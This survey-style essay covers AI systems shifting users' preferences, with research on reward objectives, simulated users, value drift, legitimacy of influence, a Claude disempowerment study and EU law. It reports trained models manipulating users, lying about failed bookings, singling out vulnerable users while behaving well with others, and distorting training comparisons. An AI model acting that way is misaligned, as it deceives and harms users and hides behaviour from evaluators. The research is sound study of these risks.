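Bob is safe from a machine that maximises real-time reward over only one or two steps. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a theorem about longer horizons, for cases with two possible reward functions, where one particular action permanently changes the person. Suppose the machine could earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person, judged by that person's own reward function, than it ever could by leaving the original person unchanged. Then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person.

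As with the partisan news feed, an early loss leads to a gain at every later step. If Bob's conversion were permanent, the machine would score 110 points less than it would by inaction at the first step and 90 more at each later step, so its total would be ahead by the third.

Shorter planning horizons prevent influence that takes many steps, but they encourage influence that takes only one. A misleading headline earns more immediate reward than ordinary news, but it leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. A machine that considers only the next reward chooses the headline, while one that plans further ahead takes the lost trust into account. Avoiding clickbait was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

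### How far the argument reaches

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare their objectives to methods already in use. Training recommenders to accumulate clicks resembles the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training language models on ratings resembles the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. Learning a reward function once and then maximising it resembles the initial objective.

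These matches are interpretations and rest on simplifications, as the paper notes. It lists the standard way of training language models on human ratings under both the final and the myopic objective. The raters are often paid annotators, and their opinion of one answer is very different from a user's final judgment of months of conversation. Designers can use the analysis to see what incentives a method would create if the match holds.

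The examples are toy cases with rewards that the authors chose. The authors reply that one example is enough to prove that an objective can fail. That is correct, but it doesn't show how often failures would occur in practice. They also assume that designers know all of a person's reward functions and how those functions change. Removing that assumption would only make the designers' task harder.

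A defender of real-time reward could accept the numbers and conclude that Bob should become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll, Foote and colleagues answer that this conclusion requires scores from different selves to be comparable, which philosophers dispute. Bob could not fix the result by objecting more strongly, either. If natural Bob raised his penalty to match the length of the plan, converted Bob could raise his reward in response, and the two could continue indefinitely. The lack of an agreed common scale is a good reason to distrust the totals, but it is also a problem for Pettigrew, whose weighted average needs one too.

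The most practical difficulty is defining an inaction policy, the baseline that the natural-shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD objectives all use to decide what the machine may do. A news feed has to show something, so it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. In the clickbait example, the authors count ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that the baseline is still useful for theory, and that designers who cannot define one have more reason to be careful. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it doesn't help anyone trying to build a system on one of these objectives.

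### Simulated users

Researchers have used simulations to study whether training would actually produce these strategies. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single spot. One that optimised only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. Users who saw random items, which stood in for having no recommender, kept more varied preferences and drifted the other way.

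The researchers then measured how much less engaging each recommender's choices would have been to users with those "natural" preferences. By this measure the long-term recommender was 35 per cent worse than the short-term one, and the short-term one was 40 per cent worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. The simulation confirms that ordinary training can lead a recommender to follow the incentive in Russell's account of social media. But the researchers had programmed the simulated users to be changeable, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence happens in practice.

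Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and falsely told users that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2 per cent of users in therapy-style conversations would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the rest.

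Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up to three quarters of the training data, though it made the models look better on standard tests. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began talking users out of booking.

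Much of this exploited users' existing preferences. A false report of a booking changes what the user believes, and the drug users already wanted encouragement. The closest case to preference change involved users undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to play down the risks, and users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. So the experiment shows that models learn to exploit whoever rates them, but it doesn't confirm that longer planning makes this worse.

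*Alignment Tampering* (2026) extends this concern by describing how a model can distort the comparisons used to train it. Developers build those comparisons from the model's own answers, and raters record which answer is better but not why. If the better answers also tend to contain some favoured keyword, training reinforces the keyword along with the quality. This corrupts the evidence about people's preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

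*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model fitted to one user could gradually shift that user's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. The paper does not test this claim. The 2 per cent result lends the claim some support, since it shows a model learning to treat vulnerable users differently.

### When a whole society moves on

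A machine can also fall behind changes that it did nothing to cause. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They represent a user's values as a position V, the assistant's picture of those values as M, and the values that would best suit current conditions as E. At each step the assistant updates its picture:

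M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

The user meanwhile learns from the environment, at a rate w, and is pulled towards the assistant's picture with a strength α, which the researchers call alignment strength. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people,

V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]

If conditions drift at a steady speed v, these two equations imply that the user eventually lags behind them by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). Without an assistant, the gap would be v/w. With α at 0.3 and λ at 0.1, it is four times as large, because the assistant keeps drawing the user back towards an earlier version of themselves. Tripling λ, so that the assistant learns faster, cuts the gap to twice v/w. If the assistant never updates, the gap keeps growing.

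Users in the model rely more on the assistant the more closely it matches their own values. If the user's values and the assistant's go out of date together, the user may not notice and will keep relying on it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They conclude that alignment should adapt over time, since a fixed target risks locking in values that no longer suit the world.

The conclusion depends on treating some set of values as best suited to current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues say that this is not an ethical claim, and that resisting a social change may sometimes be morally necessary. In their equations, the assistant can influence people only by pulling them towards their own past values. An assistant that updated quickly would serve the user's current values, much as the real-time objective does, but the model leaves out the incentive that objective creates to change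 those values.

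## Which influences on a person's preferences are acceptable

None of the eight objectives can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because the two have identical rewards and transitions. Anyone who thinks it is acceptable for the trainer to energise Diana but not for the machine to convert Bob must be relying on something else, such as how the change comes about or whether the person would want it. Several researchers have tried to identify what makes the difference.

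### Preferences about preferences

Franklin and colleagues define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes a person like or dislike something, so the term covers habits, cravings and emotional reactions as well as rankings of options.

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as a person's wish to be rid of their racist instincts. Philosophers often equate a person's real interests with what the person would want after calm, well-informed reflection. Franklin and colleagues reply that this standard itself depends on a meta-preference, since some people feel that their truest preferences emerge in emotional moments. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

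A preference-change preference is a preference about how one's preferences form. For example, you might be glad to become an opera lover but object to being hypnotised into it. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that covert influence undermines autonomy, because people cannot correctly understand why they have the preferences it produces. On this account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are fine. Drawing on behavioural science, they add that influence should be meant to serve the person's interests and should help with the person's own goals.

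They also draw a causal diagram with four parts: preference, behaviour, capability (a person's skills) and choice architecture (the surroundings in which people choose, including app layouts and other people's conduct). Behaviour affects each of the other three and is affected by them. For example, people do what they like and also come to like what they do. Choice architecture also affects which skills people acquire, and both capability and choice architecture affect preference. A company that tries only to increase clicks can therefore change preferences as a side effect.

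Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, but they give no test that sorts every case. Their paper is a framework and reports no experiments. They want a new "Preference Science" to run experiments that vary people's skills, behaviour or surroundings and measure the effect on preferences. Technology companies could already run such experiments, since they hold the data and can change an interface quickly. Franklin and colleagues want ethical and legal rules for this work.

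### A tutor and a gambling app

The diagram shows how an influence changes a person's preferences, but not whether that influence is acceptable. For example, a maths tutor and a gambling app could each leave a user wanting more of what they offer, and both would work through the same parts of the diagram. The tutor builds skill, and people tend to like what they find easy. It also sets daily exercises and sends reminders. The gambling app makes betting easy, rewards daily visits and sends reminders too.

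A person's preferences about their own preferences are a better guide to which influences are acceptable. Suppose a student wants to enjoy maths, and she can see that she enjoys it more because she can now solve the problems. Suppose also that a gambler wishes he did not want to bet. If a betting app times its bonus offers for the minutes after a heavy loss, he may not understand why the urge to bet comes when it does, and the company profits from it.

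However, deferring to meta-preferences gives different results for different users. A bored twelve-year-old may have no wish to like algebra, so a tutor that deferred to his meta-preferences would have to leave him bored. Some gamblers are happy to be gamblers, so a system that deferred to theirs could encourage them to keep gambling.

### Measurement and sour grapes

Franklin and colleagues define preference so broadly that it is hard to measure. Cravings, moods and life goals change at different speeds and sometimes in opposite directions. If the gambler's urge to bet has grown while his opinion of betting has fallen, no single number describes how his preferences changed. One list of motives that Franklin and colleagues use includes beliefs about consequences, which makes it harder to distinguish someone who hears bad news about a job from someone who stops caring about success.

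Still, a narrower definition might miss the app's main effect, which is on the urge. Researchers could keep the wide definition, report each component separately, and say which one they mean when they claim a preference has changed.

A deeper difficulty is that a system can also shape meta-preferences. The gambling app could show its user stories about professional gamblers until he was proud to be a gambler. He would then want to bet and also want to be someone who wants to bet. Asking what he thinks of that second desire would not solve the problem, because the app could change his opinion of it too.

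The political theorist Jon Elster studied a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Suppose the fox used to rate grapes at 10 and berries at 6. After failing to reach the grapes, he rates them at 3, so he is content with berries and would not trade them for grapes. Elster argued that such contentment is a poor justification for an arrangement, because the lack of grapes produced it. He contrasted this unnoticed process with deliberate character planning. An injured dancer who sets out to care more about teaching is also adjusting to what she can have, but knowingly.

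A machine could produce sour grapes by controlling what people see. Suppose a job-search assistant stops showing a woman the more ambitious openings, and a year later she sincerely says that she never really wanted that sort of work. The assistant has told her nothing false about any job, and she approves of her present preferences. But her approval is weak evidence that the assistant's influence was acceptable, because the assistant helped to cause it. If someone showed her the missing openings and her interest returned, that would reveal that her preferences had adapted to the restricted choice. If her interest did not return, the assistant might still be responsible, since a preference can outlast the shortage that created it.

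### Legitimate change

If a person's later approval cannot settle whether a change was acceptable, we might judge the change by the process that produced it. Nora Ammann takes this approach in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays about values rather than preferences. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change, where legitimacy depends on how the change came about, whatever the person ends up valuing.

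Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological coercion on its members. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it. Since all three end up with the same love of jazz, any objection to Elsa's case must concern the process. Ammann proposes looking at how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change is legitimate by this standard and Elsa's is not. Finley's is ambiguous because nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley did not seek them out either, and such feeds can encourage compulsive viewing.

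This account explains what is wrong with the job-search assistant, whose user could not redirect a process she could not see. It also distinguishes a student who can drop her lessons from a gambler who finds he cannot stop. Compulsory schooling is harder to judge, because children cannot opt out of it. Ammann calls the account provisional and proposes to test it on parenting and education. The account would also forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the people affected could somehow back out, and Ammann accepts this drawback.

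The ability to stop also becomes less valuable as a person's preferences change. A gambler who is proud of gambling may be able to delete the app at any time but never want to. A safeguard that relies on this ability therefore has to work early, while people still have preferences that might lead them to stop.

### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran try to turn such concerns into constraints that a designer could write down. In their "Constructive Alignment", the designer's task is to control how a person's preferences develop. The system may try to improve the person's well-being, but only through policies that respect certain limits.

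Their model resembles a DR-MDP, but it separates people's beliefs from their preferences, and the system's actions from how designers set up the interaction. It also divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They propose five criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Possible measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
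| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's layers of preference stays within a limit | Number of pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite orders | How to identify the layers |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person does not wish things had gone differently | Dissatisfaction, judged by final preferences | How to elicit it, and when to ask |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have been under a baseline policy | Distance between average preferences under the two policies | The baseline, the measure of distance and the limits |
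| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences do not grow | Scores for the accuracy of forecasts | What counts as an error where evidence is limited |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | How strongly the person's actions affect what happens next | The constraint itself, which Kanwal and Tran describe only in words |

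The woman with the job-search assistant would meet the requirement of reflective endorsement, since by her final preferences she has nothing to regret. A gambling app that stated its odds correctly could satisfy epistemic integrity. Bounded influence therefore has to do much of the work. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time t as

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

where θₜ is the person's preferences at that time, E is an average over the ways events might go, π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline and d is a measure of distance. They cap both Δ(t) at each step and its total over time.

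Suppose we score a student's interest in maths from 0 to 1, and an AI tutor raises it from 0.2 to 0.6. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor. If a human tutor would have raised her interest to 0.5, the AI tutor's influence is 0.1. If the baseline is no tuition, and her interest would have stayed at 0.2, the AI tutor's influence is 0.4. A gambling company could likewise choose a rival's app as its baseline and report almost no influence. The result therefore depends largely on the baseline, and the formula contains no basis for choosing one.

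The formula also has two technical weaknesses. First, it compares averages, so it can miss polarisation. If a feed is equally likely to push a moderate user to −1 or +1 on a political scale, the average stays at 0, as if the feed had no effect on him. Second, Kanwal and Tran intend the cap at each step to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline. A cap of 0.4 would allow an overnight jump of 0.3 but forbid a drift that reaches 0.5 over ten years. Designers could fix the first weakness by measuring the distance before averaging, and the second by limiting how much the distance grows from one step to the next.

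Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and report no experiments with it. They mention their earlier research, which found that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences and that correcting those theories changes the preferences. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination.

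### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, proposes aligning an AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role instead of with preferences, and having everyone with a stake in those standards help negotiate them. If people change their minds only because they have learned something, a system can serve the preferences they would have if they were fully informed. That approach fails when someone's values change and the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones.

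The standard for a general-purpose assistant is what a good assistant would do. It would admit that it is unsure what the person wants. It would help the person make hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It would let the person's values grow without manipulating or restricting them, and it might refuse to harm others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. Raters who compare a language model's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which answer they would want for themselves. This is a fair description of much current training, so developers would not have to start again to adopt the proposal.

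A role gives clear guidance about the tutor, because good tutors leave their students able to work alone. A tutor that made a student dependent on it would fail even if the student loved every lesson. A role gives less guidance about the gambling app, because people disagree about what a good gambling app would be, or whether there should be any. The paper also says, citing Ammann, that a good assistant allows values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, so designers would still need an account of which changes are legitimate. The proposal's advantage is that they would look for this account in public negotiation, where a single app has less power over the outcome than it has over one user's opinion of himself.

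### The charge of paternalism

The contented gambler could object to all these proposals. He likes betting, nobody has lied to him, and he does not see why a software designer should decide whether his preference has an acceptable origin. This objection applies especially to Kanwal and Tran's five "meta-preferences", because these are limits on the system that someone other than the user may set. Franklin and colleagues, by contrast, use the word for a person's own wishes.

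Defenders can reply that the limits restrict the system and leave the person free. Ammann's standard allows the gambler to love betting if he directed the change himself, and applying it requires no judgement about whether betting is good. Franklin and colleagues cite "libertarian paternalism", the view that influence should guide people towards their own goals without coercing them or changing those goals. Kanwal and Tran add that no design is neutral. An app has to present its options in some order, and that order will influence users whether or not the designer thinks about its effects.

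The reply succeeds for rules about how the app may treat him, such as a ban on offers timed to follow heavy losses. It is less convincing if an assistant sets out to cure him of gambling. Kanwal and Tran say intervention may be necessary to preserve agency in cases such as addiction. The assistant is helping the gambler if he wants to stop. If he does not, someone has judged his preference defective, and the defenders should admit that this is paternalism and argue for it.

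### Signs of harm in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in ordinary use, whereas persuasion and feed experiments measure changes that researchers bring about. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

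The study defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are untrue to their values, or their actions do not fit those values. Values here are lasting principles, not preferences that apply only in particular situations. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

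Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild potential was more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

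In the cases involving value judgements, users typically asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was behaving badly. Claude gave firm verdicts, calling people "toxic" or "manipulative", and users rarely argued. The users had asked for this influence, so a rule against covert or unwanted influence would not prohibit it.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that harm had occurred involving beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and involving actions in 0.018 per cent, including users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. They found no such signs for value judgements, the category closest to preference change. But their method relied on users showing signs of harm within the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted might not see the change as harmful.

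In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. This fits Williams and colleagues' finding that training on user feedback can reward harmful behaviour. However, in a direct test of this incentive, Sharma and colleagues used one of the models that score answers during training to choose among Claude's replies to 360 artificial prompts, and this did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

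The rates are rough estimates of how often conversations look risky. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of the automatic ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The study also covers only one company's users. Because it examines each conversation in isolation and does not measure anyone's values before and after, it cannot estimate how often Claude changed what someone wanted.

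### What European law prohibits

Franklin and colleagues cite Article 5 of the draft EU AI Act as recognising that the way preferences change matters. The passage they quote covered subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The adopted wording, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that employs either kind of technique if three conditions hold:

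- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion rule prohibits AI systems that distort behaviour by exploiting the vulnerabilities of a person or group. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines leave "lawful persuasion" outside both rules, Inside Privacy reports. According to the law firm Wiggin, whether the rules cover a system depends partly on how transparent it is. Article 5 also bans some forms of surveillance and social control. From 2 December 2026, an amendment will also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

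The rules on manipulation cover behaviour and decisions but do not mention preferences. They might apply to the gambling app that times its offers to follow heavy losses, if a regulator judged the technique purposefully manipulative and the likely harm significant. They would be difficult to apply to the job-search assistant, whose user lost her ambitions gradually, without any single identifiable decision, and has no complaint. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action.
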